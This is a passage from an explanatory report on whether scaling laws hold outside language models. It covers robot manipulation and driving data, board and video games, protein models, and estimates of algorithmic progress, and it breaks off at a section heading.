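| Compute | 24 | −0.105 | 50-fold | 736-fold |

The last column leaves out the constant, which amounts to assuming that failures could fall to zero. Even then, halving the failures would take a larger increase than the typical experiment covered. The best success rate in each experiment averaged 67%. Raising that to 99% means cutting failures 33-fold, which would take about ten million times as much data at the median exponent.

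These averages combine very different tasks, so they may not describe any of those tasks. All 24 compute fits come from one paper, yet the average exponent ranges from −0.304 for a group of kitchen tasks to −0.050 for tasks in a study room. At those exponents, halving the failures takes about ten times the compute for the kitchen tasks and about a million times for the study-room tasks.

The fits are also weak. A power law with a constant has three adjustable numbers, so it can often pass exactly through three data points whether or not the robot's performance follows a power law. One fit has a minimum failure rate of −45%, which is impossible. The averages also leave out about one in eight fits because their exponents were outside the expected range, a rule that would exclude any experiment in which more data made the robot worse.

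Sartor and Thompson conclude that robots improve faster with scale than language models do. But they fit robot failure rates with a formula that includes a constant, then compare the results with Kaplan's laws for language-model loss, which have no constant. Chinchilla's formula for language-model loss does include one, and its exponents of about 0.3 are no lower than those for robots.

The most useful result is that additional data helped much less on new tasks than on familiar ones. The average data exponent was −0.389 for tasks the robot had trained on and −0.155 for new ones. Halving the failures would therefore take about six times as much data for familiar tasks and 88 times as much for new ones. There were only 42 such fits, but the difference matters because a robot has to handle unfamiliar cases to replace a worker.

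### Variety matters more than repetition

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, tested a data scaling law much more carefully. They recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Their two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. For each task, they recorded 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects in the same place, and 120 in each of 32 places with the same object.

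The researchers trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the objects or places, and tested each policy 40 times on objects or places that weren't in its training data. A tester scored each step of the task out of three points. To reduce bias, they tested several policies together and chose at random which one controlled the robot next.

Scores on new objects and places improved roughly as a power law in the number of objects and places in the training data. Policies trained on eight objects scored over 80% of the available points, and those trained on 32 scored over 90%. Sartor and Thompson give the exponents as −0.446 to −0.844, so halving the gap to a perfect score took between 2.3 and 4.7 times as many objects or places. Adding demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping, and policies trained on half the demonstrations did about as well as those trained on all of them.

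Lin and colleagues then used this result to plan data collection for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected enough demonstrations in one afternoon for the robot to succeed about 90% of the time in places it hadn't seen. However, each policy does only one task with one kind of object. The researchers did not study generalisation to new tasks because they thought it would require data from thousands of tasks.

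Language-model scaling laws rely on assumptions that fit robots badly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists three: all data is equally informative, compute is the only cost, and lower loss means a better model. Robot recordings are so similar to one another that much of a dataset behaves like repeated data. Collecting them also takes robots, operators and time to reset the scene, none of which a FLOP count includes.

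Precision adds a further cost. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) covers three tasks: inserting a peg, stacking blocks and rolling a ball. In all three, the failure rate fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations. The number needed for a fixed success rate followed a much steeper formula:

log N = a + b/(P − c)

N is the number of demonstrations, P is the error the task allows, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Suppose a task that allows an error 2 mm above the limit c takes ten times as many demonstrations as very loose work. A task that allows only 1 mm above c would then take 100 times as many as the loose work, and one that allows half a millimetre would take 10,000 times as many. At c itself, no number of demonstrations would be enough. A limit like this would make the sufficiency assumption false for a particular task. The limit presumably depends on the robot, its cameras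 and the training method, so developers might be able to lower it with better equipment rather than more data.

### Does lower prediction error make a better robot?

Testing a robot thousands of times is slow and expensive, so many researchers instead measure a model's error in predicting recordings it wasn't trained on. Lin and colleagues found that this error often didn't correspond to how well the model performed on a real robot.

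Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) defend prediction error as a measure of performance in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, provided the model never trains on the same example twice. When they re-analysed earlier experiments with simple computer games, lower prediction error went with higher scores in every game (correlations of −0.94 or stronger).

Robot developers can't always get enough data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) trained a model with 5 billion parameters on an eighth, a quarter, a half or all of about 20,000 hours of recordings. More data lowered the prediction error, and so did a larger model. But with only an eighth or a quarter of the recordings, the error fell at first, then rose as the model overfitted.

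Pearce and colleagues avoided this problem by using 8.6 years of recorded play from *Bleeding Edge*, an online combat game, with 14 days of robot-arm recordings as a smaller check. Some of their models predicted the next picture and others predicted the player's next action. They wanted to know how quickly the best model size grows with compute, and the answer depended heavily on the design:

| What the model predicts | How it receives each picture | Exponent for best model size | Growth in best size for 1,000 times the compute |
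|---|---|---|---|
| Next picture | 256 tokens | 0.49 | 30-fold |
| Next picture | 540 tokens | 0.62 | 72-fold |
| Player's next action | 540 tokens | 0.32 | 9-fold |
| Player's next action | One summary from a small image network | 0.66 | 95-fold |

Part of the difference between the last two rows comes from the fitting method. The runs behind the 0.32 were too short for the usual method, and the alternative used for them would have given 0.47 instead of 0.66 in the last row. The researchers also suggest that the figure is low because only 16 of the 556 tokens in each step describe the player's action, so the model gets little feedback for each FLOP.

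Pearce and colleagues' scaling law for predicting images extrapolated well to a run with ten times more compute. Power laws therefore appear outside language too, but developers have to measure them again for each design. The researchers also found that world models with lower loss tended to produce better video (correlations of around 0.8), but they did not test the models on a robot.

The best evidence so far for a compute scaling law in robotics comes from Meta. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters, using between 2 × 10¹⁹ and 9.5 × 10²² FLOP. Their data came from 23 public datasets covering 12 kinds of robot. To plan a task, the system receives a picture of the finished result and searches for movements whose predicted outcome best matches it.

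The researchers fitted a curve to the models with up to 2 billion parameters and used it to predict the error of the larger ones. The predictions were off by 0.0006 on recordings from a real robot, where the models' error was a little over 0.2. An ordinary power law did about three times worse, so they used one whose exponent changes with compute.

Compute also improved what the models could do. In a simulated kitchen, they learned to move an arm to a target at around 10²⁰ FLOP and to avoid dropping an object on the way at around 3 × 10²⁰. They began to get round an obstacle at about 10²¹ FLOP, but none could push an object towards a target until about 10²². On a real robot arm, success rates generally rose with model size. These are the results for the two largest models:

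| Parameters | Grasp an object | Lift it | Pick it up and place it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% |

The researchers also tested π0.5, a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It succeeded on 53% of the pick-and-place trials, 5% of the grasps and none of the lifts. The comparison is loose because π0.5 received written instructions instead of a picture and had extra training on data from this type of robot. Zholus and colleagues suspect it failed at lifting because those recordings mostly show picking and placing and rarely include the word "lift".

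The compute law depended on the training method and the network design. With the first training procedure, smaller models often got round the obstacle better than larger ones. Results followed compute much more closely after the researchers trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two and gave them sharper images. The new procedure also lowered the fitted error floor. Earlier in the project, the researchers had found that scaling was predictable with one version of the image-processing network, but not with the previous version.

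They had also nearly run out of useful data. According to their fitted formula, the largest run should come within about 3% of the lowest error possible with that training method and data. This run would cost less than $100,000 at Grok 4's price per FLOP. Meta could easily afford a run a thousand times larger, but the formula predicts almost no improvement on this measure without more data or a better method. Other researchers can test these results because Meta has released the models and code, and the recordings were already public.

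### Self-driving cars

Driving data is much easier to collect, because every trip in a car with sensors adds to it. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving by the human safety drivers of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. They trained 84 models, with up to 118 million parameters, to use five seconds of traffic to predict where cars, pedestrians and cyclists would go in the next 11 seconds. The seven compute budgets they used for training covered a little over two orders of magnitude.

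The loss followed a power law with a constant term. The best model size grew with compute C as C^0.63, and the best number of examples as C^0.44. At the same compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so driving needs far more data for each parameter. The researchers suspect this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model has to see a great deal of it to learn the rare situations.

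To test whether lower loss meant better driving, Baniodeh and colleagues briefly trained the models further and let them control a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. They counted a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell as training compute grew. Only the scale of the models changed, so the result is good evidence that prediction and driving improve together within one design. Earlier studies that found prediction error to be a poor guide to driving had compared models with different designs.

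The result is weaker evidence about how safe a larger model would be on the road. The failure count measures how closely the car follows a human driver, so it can't show whether the car drives better than one. The models also received the positions of other road users directly, so the test leaves out many of the mistakes a car could make in recognising what its sensors detect. The researchers warn that their range of compute is too narrow to establish a power law for driving failures. Waymo's public summary, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, is less cautious and presents the result as a sign that more data and compute can improve real-world driving.

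Baniodeh and colleagues' curve also flattened at the largest compute budgets. They think the likely causes are the limited data, overlapping examples and the simplified description of each scene. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), which used a different simulator, imitation models approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes. If the causes are in the data, developers may be able to remove the plateau, but not with more compute alone.

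### What the robot companies have found

The largest experiments come from companies that sell robots or the models that control them. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) describes training on 270,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects. The company varied the amount of this data and trained each model further on 16 sets of tasks. Prediction error fell as a power law in the amount of data. Success on real robots also rose, in tests where evaluators didn't know which model they were judging.

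Generalist AI also varied model size. A model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. This suggests robots need both more data and larger models. Outsiders can't check the compute curve, though, because the company reports compute only as a fraction of its largest run and keeps its data private.

Generalist AI released GEN-1, the successor to GEN-0, in April 2026 after training it on over half a million hours of data. The company compared the two models on servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-0 succeeded 19% of the time on average without pre-training and 64% with it, while GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task.

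The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence that pre-training on human recordings helps robots, because the company compared versions of the same model with and without it. The rise to 99% shows much less about scaling. At Sartor and Thompson's median exponent, going from 270,000 to 500,000 hours of data would cut failures from 36% to about 31%, not to 1%. The company also used more compute, added reinforcement learning, and changed how it trained and ran the model. Without separate tests of each change, outsiders can't tell which mattered most. Generalist AI acknowledges that other tasks it has tried don't reach 99%.

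In August, Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a model that had been in pre-training for over eight months and could copy a new task from a demonstration lasting seconds. According to the technology site tbreak, it succeeded 59% of the time on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar, and 83% of the time after brief training on five minutes of data. Learning new tasks this quickly is close to the ability that Cotra expected to require long training horizons, although these tasks are very simple.

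Dyna Robotics has published a test over a much wider range of data. It trained its DYNA-2 model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million hours of first-person video of people, keeping the mix of sources the same. topicqueue, in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, gives the scores on 14 tasks after some further training on robot data:

| Hours of human video | Average score |
|---|---|
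| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% |

Each tenfold increase in video added 11 points on average. At that rate, a score of 97% would take four more tenfold increases, to ten billion hours. But averages can hide sudden progress. In another set of tests, before any training on robot data, the model never turned a key in a lockbox after training on up to 100,000 hours of video, but it succeeded 90% of the time after training on a million hours.

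The prediction error barely changed by comparison. gmagazine gives its exponent as −0.018, so a thousandfold increase in video lowered the error by only 12%. Some human movement is impossible to predict, and the fitted law has no constant term to account for this, so the avoidable part of the error may have fallen much faster. Even so, the error curve alone would have given little idea of how much the robot's skills would improve. Dyna Robotics (2026) describes the improvement as smooth and free of plateaus, but four data points are weak evidence for that.

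Two smaller studies also found steady gains from more data. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) found no sign of saturation after 20,000 hours of recordings from nine kinds of robot. NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) reports regular improvement with the logarithm of the hours of human video, up to 20,854 hours. Like Dyna's results, these are scaling laws for data. They support the view that robots will keep improving as companies collect more recordings, but they don't show what extra compute would achieve without more recordings.

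### Why is robot data scarce, and what could replace it?

People have put text on the internet for decades for their own reasons, but have had no similar reason to record how their hands move. Sartor and Thompson point out that when a person steers a robot to record a demonstration, each robot can produce at most 24 hours of data a day. The public datasets behind *RoboJEPA* contain 6,692 hours of recordings that include the robot's movements, or about nine months of continuous activity.

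The roboticist Ken Goldberg calls the shortage a "100,000-year data gap" in the title of a paper listed in *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026). A person reading 200 words a minute without a break would need about 100,000 years to read the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3. Dyna's million hours amount to 114 years.

Companies can already train on recordings much faster than they can make them. Generalist AI wrote in 2025 that its training system could process 6.85 years of recordings in a day, while it was collecting 10,000 more hours a week. One day of training could therefore process six weeks of new recordings.

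Video of people is the cheapest alternative to robot data. The *DreamDojo* project pre-trained a world model on 44,000 hours of first-person video because robot data was slow and costly to collect and covered too few objects and places. Ordinary video doesn't record how hard a hand grips or which commands would make a robot do the same thing, so Generalist AI pays people to wear pincers that record their small movements. This yields more useful but more expensive data. Results from GEN-1 and DYNA-2 suggest that a model can learn a great deal from people before it controls a robot.

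Simulation comes closest to turning compute directly into data. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), Ai, Dai and colleagues trained one policy on about 1,000 simulated robots with different bodies and two, four or six legs. The policy then controlled real robots without further training. Walking suits this approach because simulators can model legs and floors fairly well. Cloth, cables and food are much harder to simulate, and robots that learn to handle objects in a simulator often struggle with real objects.

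Fleets of working robots could produce data as a by-product. A thousand robots working 16 hours a day would record almost 6 million hours a year, far more than any dataset described above. But if they all packed the same boxes in the same factory, Lin and colleagues' results suggest that most of those hours would add little. Companies also need robots good enough to sell before they can have a large fleet. The existing scaling laws don't help much to predict what would happen once they had one, because, as *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out, they don't describe a robot that keeps learning new skills after it starts work.

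Self-driving cars have an advantage here because they can also learn from other drivers. Baniodeh and colleagues found that ten miles of watching other road users were as useful as two or three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's own drivers. All the observations came from Waymo's cars, so video from other sources might be less useful.

The most promising result for compute-based forecasts comes from connecting robots to large language models that can also process images. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) compared such models with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters as the basis for a robot policy. With only ten demonstrations, the largest model scored 87.8%, slightly more than the smallest model's 85.6% with 50. Compute already used to train on text and images therefore replaced four fifths of the demonstrations. If this holds for harder tasks, robots will benefit from larger language models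 even while robot data remains scarce. However, the comparison doesn't isolate compute, because the largest model also differs from the smallest in its design and training data.

Nobody can yet say how many hours of robot data would be enough, partly because some hours are more useful than others. The blogger varunnair191587, in *Scaling Blind*, complains that the field has no accepted way to tell whether a dataset will produce a better robot before training on it. If so, companies could collect millions of hours of data and then find they had recorded the wrong things.

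### What can robots do now?

General-purpose language models can already control a robot to some extent. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Like the *ScaleVLA* result, this suggests that a model can learn things from text and images that help with physical work. The test was in simulation, though, and the model still failed more than a third of the time.

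Models built for robots do better on narrower work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. With that success rate, a robot that packed one part a minute would make about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift. With GEN-1's 99%, it would make about five. Whether that is good enough depends on how much each mistake costs and whether the robot can correct it without help.

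These results are good evidence that robots are improving. The success rates of 96% and 99% are far above the 67% average in the papers that Sartor and Thompson collected up to 2024, but they come from tasks that developers chose and prepared for. Full economic automation would also require robots to do work like repairing old plumbing, where every house is different and a mistake can cause a flood. No published scaling law covers such a wide range of tasks, so forecasts that include manual work have to assume that the trends will extend to that work.

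## Do scaling laws hold in games, biology and other fields?

Researchers looked for scaling laws in other fields soon after finding them in language. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained the same type of network on images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems. In each field, the loss fell towards a constant as a power law in model size and in compute. The best model size for a given amount of compute, C, grew as roughly C^0.7 in every field. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because they used much the same method as Kaplan's earlier study of language, whose similar exponent turned out to be wrong.

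### Images and mathematics

Henighan and colleagues trained image models with about ten thousand to a billion parameters to predict photographs one colour value at a time. The photographs were tiny, and the researchers varied their size to see how detail affects scaling. Their fits give the compute needed for near-perfect prediction, at which the model typically gives a real picture about 37% of the probability that a perfect model would:

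| Picture size in pixels | Exponent for compute | Compute for near-perfect prediction (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 0.19 | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| 16 × 16 | 0.16 | 1.5 × 10³⁰ |
| 32 × 32 | 0.10 | 2 × 10⁴⁶ |

The largest models came close to this standard for the smallest pictures. For pictures the size of a desktop icon, the compute required is about 200,000 times Cotra's evolution anchor. This figure extrapolates so far that it could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude, but it shows that a goal can require an unattainable amount of compute even when the scaling law is perfectly regular.

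Few applications need a perfect model of pixels. When the researchers trained the same models a little further to name the object in a picture, the error rate fell as a power law in model size. It kept falling in models with more than ten million parameters, even though their loss on predicting pixels had almost stopped improving. Someone who looked only at that loss would have wrongly concluded that larger models were no longer worth building. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) later found power laws for a different method, which generates a coarse picture first and then adds detail.

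A program with an adjustable difficulty setting generated the mathematics problems. The models were trained on levels 3 to 10 and tested on levels up to 19. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but only because they had learned the training problems better. Models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well at every level.

Each problem has one right answer, so a perfect model's loss would be zero. But on problems harder than the training set, the fitted loss levelled off at 0.14 in the fit against compute and at 0.28 in the fit against model size. The remaining loss must therefore come from the training data, the method or the fit. AI systems have since reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the limit fitted to one kind of model was a poor guide to what other systems could achieve.

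### Hex, where small boards predict large ones

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) studied Hex, a two-player board game in which players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones chose Hex because the board can be any size, and trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 with AlphaZero, a DeepMind method that learns by playing against itself and searches through possible moves. The largest training runs used about 10¹² FLOP on the smallest board and 10¹⁷ on the largest. Jones measured playing strength with Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives each one's chance of winning.

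On every board, the best rating stayed low at first, then rose by about 500 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and levelled off at perfect play. In the middle of this range, a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. Each step up in board size required seven times as much compute for perfect play. Curves fitted to the smaller boards accurately predicted the results on larger ones, and the predictions improved quickly as Jones fitted the curves to more boards.

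Jones's fitted formula predicts that perfect play on a 9 × 9 Hex board takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. For a 19 × 19 board, the size used in Go, it predicts roughly 4 × 10²⁴, a little more than PaLM's training run. Nobody has checked an extrapolation that long, but Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts depend on this kind of relationship, in which a harder task requires a larger but finite and predictable amount of compute. Hex is an unusually favourable case, though, because the program creates its own data by playing, the rules settle who won, and perfect play is known to exist.

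Jones also measured how well extra search during a game can replace training. Ten times more training made up for about 15 times less search. At that rate, matching a hundredfold increase in training takes about 225 times as much search, which is less than the thousandfold increase in Ord's argument about reinforcement learning. Search can replace training only up to a point, because the rating of any one trained network follows an S-shaped curve as search increases. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a more flexible formula to Jones's data and could predict ratings at high levels of search from ratings at lower levels.

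### Video games need a different measure

Video games often lack the natural measure of skill that board games have. In StarPilot, a simple shooting game, the player earns a point for each enemy destroyed and ten for reaching the end. Scoring the first five or ten points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but a player who can do that needs little more skill to score 15 or 20. As a result, the average score rises unevenly with compute.

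*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the least compute that any of the paper's models needed to reach that score. This makes performance proportional to compute by definition. The paper's empirical finding was that intrinsic performance depends on model size and the amount of play through almost the same formula that Kaplan had found for language. A serious drawback for forecasters is that the measure can't predict a score that no model has yet reached, because nobody knows how much compute that score requires.

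The same study contains one of the few direct tests of Cotra's horizon length. Hilton and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and rewarded each correct answer immediately. They then had the training program spread the credit for each reward over up to 256 earlier answers, which added noise like that from delayed feedback. The number of examples needed for 99% accuracy was roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. For long horizons, this supports Cotra's decision to multiply compute by horizon length, but it suggests that horizon length matters less when horizons are short. The test was very artificial, because no answer affected the next digit and the model never had to plan.

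They also estimated how quickly an infinitely large network would learn. On StarPilot, it would still need about 10,000 times as much play as a person to reach the same score, and on Dota 2 about 100 to 1,000 times as much. People have a head start from years of seeing and playing, and pre-training the network should narrow the gap. But the estimates suggest that making a network bigger won't by itself make it learn a new game as efficiently as a person.

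Zheng and colleagues returned to StarPilot in 2026 and added Craftax, a game about exploring dungeons and fighting. They gave programs Elo ratings by having them play the same levels and counting the higher score as a win. They used runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP to predict the ratings at 10¹⁸, and were accurate to within about six percentage points of win rate. At 10¹⁹, both programs did about 11 points worse than predicted. Ordinary scores were much harder to extrapolate, especially in Craftax. But an Elo rating only compares programs with one another, so a rising rating doesn't show how close any of them is to mastering the game. The largest Craftax run earned a record 54% of the possible reward, but used over 30 times as much play as the previous best.

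### When larger networks play worse

AlphaZero doesn't scale as smoothly in every board game as it does in Hex. Neumann and Gros (2024) studied four other games in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*. Playing strength grew steadily with network size in Connect Four and Pentago. In checkers and Oware, a game of capturing seeds, it grew at first, but beyond a certain size larger networks played worse. In Oware, networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the larger networks had not simply reached perfect play.

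The likely cause is how the games end. In Connect Four and Pentago, players fill the board, which can happen in a huge number of ways. In checkers and Oware they empty it, so many games finish in the same few positions, which appear very often in the training data. Larger networks became better at judging these endings and worse at judging openings. The gain did not make up for the loss, because openings matter more and a simple search can solve most endings. The largest Oware network learned the openings early in training and then partly forgot them. The evidence is less clear for checkers, where the repeated endings have a more gradual effect on the data.

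Zheng and colleagues found a milder version of this in Craftax. Over a short range of compute, a smaller network beat a larger one, apparently because the programs were learning to enter the dungeon and forgetting how to fight. The larger network soon regained its lead and the overall trend continued, but anyone who had tested only that range would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### Proteins: lower loss, mixed results

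A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists have recorded billions of these chains as strings of letters. A protein language model learns to predict missing or subsequent letters, much as an ordinary language model predicts text. *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* (2024) describes over 300 such models, with 3.5 million to 10.7 billion parameters. When models were trained repeatedly on the standard database, some showed diminishing returns and others overfitted. Adding more varied sequences from environmental samples avoided these problems, and the researchers then found scaling laws for predicting both missing and subsequent letters. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* (2025) used similar laws to plan a model with 46 billion parameters. However, *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (2024) found that training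 loss plateaued, which shows that gains from scaling are not guaranteed.

Biologists usually want to know whether a mutated protein will still work. The standard test ranks mutations by the probability a model assigns to the resulting protein, then compares this ranking with laboratory measurements. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance on this test declines once models exceed a certain size. The blog post *protein lms* (arogozhnikov, 2026), which summarises a review by Pascal Notin, reports that several families of models stop improving at about a billion parameters and get worse beyond five billion. Even simple methods that use a protein's shape and its known relatives do better. Evo and Evo 2, which are trained on DNA instead of protein sequences, rank near the bottom.

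More data doesn't reliably help either. Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, compared 14 versions of one small model, each trained on the public database of protein sequences as it stood in a different year from 2011 to 2024. The average correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory results never rose above 0.38, and it fell between 2018 and 2021 while the database gained a billion sequences. Adding a tenth of the laboratory measurements to the training data raised the average correlation to 0.52. That comparison overstates the benefit of laboratory data, because some of those measurements came from the same positions in the protein as the test mutations. For one thoroughly studied protein, however, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to over 0.6 as the database grew.

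Lower loss may not help, because common sequences aren't always the ones that work best. A sequence may be common in the database because biologists have studied its host heavily or because many species inherited it. A larger model can learn these patterns, which lowers its loss without improving its predictions of how mutations affect a protein. Hou and colleagues found that model size, training data and chance can all push the predicted probabilities away from a protein's real fitness. *Protein Language Models* similarly argues that scaling helps only if the databases accurately represent which proteins work.

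The decline isn't universal. In *ProtLingo* (2026), whose tests include mutation effects, the larger conventional models generally scored best. OpenAI also saw predictable gains on protein benchmarks while developing GPT-4b micro, a language model with extra biological training. But OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* says such benchmarks are often of limited value, because a better score may not mean a model is more useful in the laboratory.

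### A general model designs proteins

Large general-purpose models may offer a way around these limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code, work that biologists had mostly left to specialised models. In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acids and chose which designs to test. Of the 322 proteins tested, 35 (10.9%) attached to their target. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, notes that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is only rough.

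In a computer test of designing proteins around a required fragment, OpenAI's best internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, against 27.8% for the specialised model RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. General-purpose models are also improving at judging mutations, a task specialised models have struggled with. According to *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, GPT-6.2 scored 0.57 at ranking mutations by their effect on stability, up from 0.41 for GPT-5.6. The general-purpose models are still weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, and they may have memorised the answers to some of the computer tests.

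This is more encouraging for compute-based forecasts than the record of protein language models. If a general model can apply what it learned from text and code to biology, AI can advance in a field that lacks a good scaling law of its own. But OpenAI hasn't shown how these results change with training compute, and the laboratory test still depended on specialised models.

### Where do the laws fail?

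| Field | What scales | Range tested | Does task performance follow? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Loss, with model size and compute | About 10,000 to 1 billion parameters | Yes, for recognising objects | Detailed pictures need vastly more compute |
| Generated mathematics problems | Loss, with model size and compute | Up to nine difficulty levels beyond training | Yes, but harder problems improve only as training loss falls | Training method and range of problems |
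| Hex | Elo rating, with compute | 10¹² to 10¹⁷ FLOP | Yes, up to perfect play | Seven times the compute for each larger board |
| Checkers and Oware | Playing strength, with network size | Sizes on both sides of the peak | No, larger networks eventually play worse | Repeated endings in the training data |
| StarPilot and Craftax | Elo rating, with compute | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ FLOP | Partly, but scores are hard to predict | Uneven rewards and forgotten skills |
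| Proteins | Loss, with model size and data | 3.5 million to 10.7 billion parameters | Mixed, and mutation predictions often get worse | Repetitive data that only partly reflects what works |

Narrow data explains some of these failures. Protein models overfitted when researchers trained them repeatedly on one database, and more varied sequences helped. Robots similarly gain more from new objects and places than from repeated demonstrations. But larger Oware networks got worse even though the programs can generate unlimited games.

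A mismatch between the training objective and the real goal explains more, though it isn't always harmful. Image models kept getting better at naming objects as they learned to predict pixels, which is a very different task. The outcome seems to depend on whether the patterns a model must learn to lower its loss further are also useful for the task. In photographs, these patterns apparently include the shapes of objects, while in protein databases they include patterns that merely reflect ancestry and how the proteins were sampled. This explanation fits the results only in hindsight, so researchers still have to measure performance on the task itself.

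The game experiments by Jones and by Zheng and colleagues used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Grok 4's training run used about 50 million times as much. A scaling law that holds in these experiments might fail at larger scales, and a larger network or a better method might reverse a decline like the one in Oware.

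## How much of past progress came from compute rather than algorithms and data?

Cotra and Davidson treat algorithmic progress as a multiplier that lowers the compute requirement every year, regardless of how much compute grows. To check this, we would need to know how much of past progress came from better methods. This is hard to work out from the historical record, as it is from METR's trend, because compute, methods, data and research staff all grew together.

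### Counting better methods in units of compute

Researchers compare methods by their *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an old method's performance:

compute-equivalent gain = FLOP needed with the old method ÷ FLOP needed with the new one

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, arrived at the 44-fold gain that Cotra cited by counting the compute that newer networks needed to match AlexNet, which had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of pictures. The gain is the product of two savings:

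| Network | Reduction in passes through the pictures | Reduction in compute per pass | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22 | 2 | 44 |

AlexNet made 90 passes through the training images. EfficientNet needed about four, each with half the computation, so its training took about 44 times less computation in total (22 × 2).

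The result depends on fairly arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and if its designers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the learning-rate schedule for the newer networks, which often made them look two to four times more efficient without much effect on their final accuracy.

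The choice of accuracy target matters even more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy, counting only a network's top guess, halved every 7.7 months. That accuracy is close to AlexNet's level. For 88%, about the limit of the best networks at the time, the compute needed halved every 20 days.

### The 22,000-fold estimate for language models

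Retraining a decade of language models would be expensive, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used published results instead. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known errors on standard texts. They then took Hoffmann's scaling law and assumed that parameters and data become more effective at a constant rate:

effective parameters = N × e^(g × years)

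effective data = D × e^(h × years)

The fitted values of g and h imply that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months. In the published version, Ho and colleagues give a 90% interval of about two to 22 months, so methods could have become anywhere from 1.5 to 64 times as efficient each year.

Extending the central trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 22,000. Physical compute grew roughly a millionfold over the same period, which makes it responsible for nearly 60% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. But no comparison in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000, and Ho and colleagues call their extrapolation naive.

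The paper also estimates how much each factor contributed to the fall in prediction error, by adding the improvements in every order and averaging each one's contribution. Better algorithms account for about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, but only 7% of the improvement from a 2018 model to GPT-3. Across the comparisons, larger models and datasets account for 60% to 95%. Compute therefore seems to have mattered more than algorithms on both measures, though the two measures give quite different shares.

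### Is the estimate too high?

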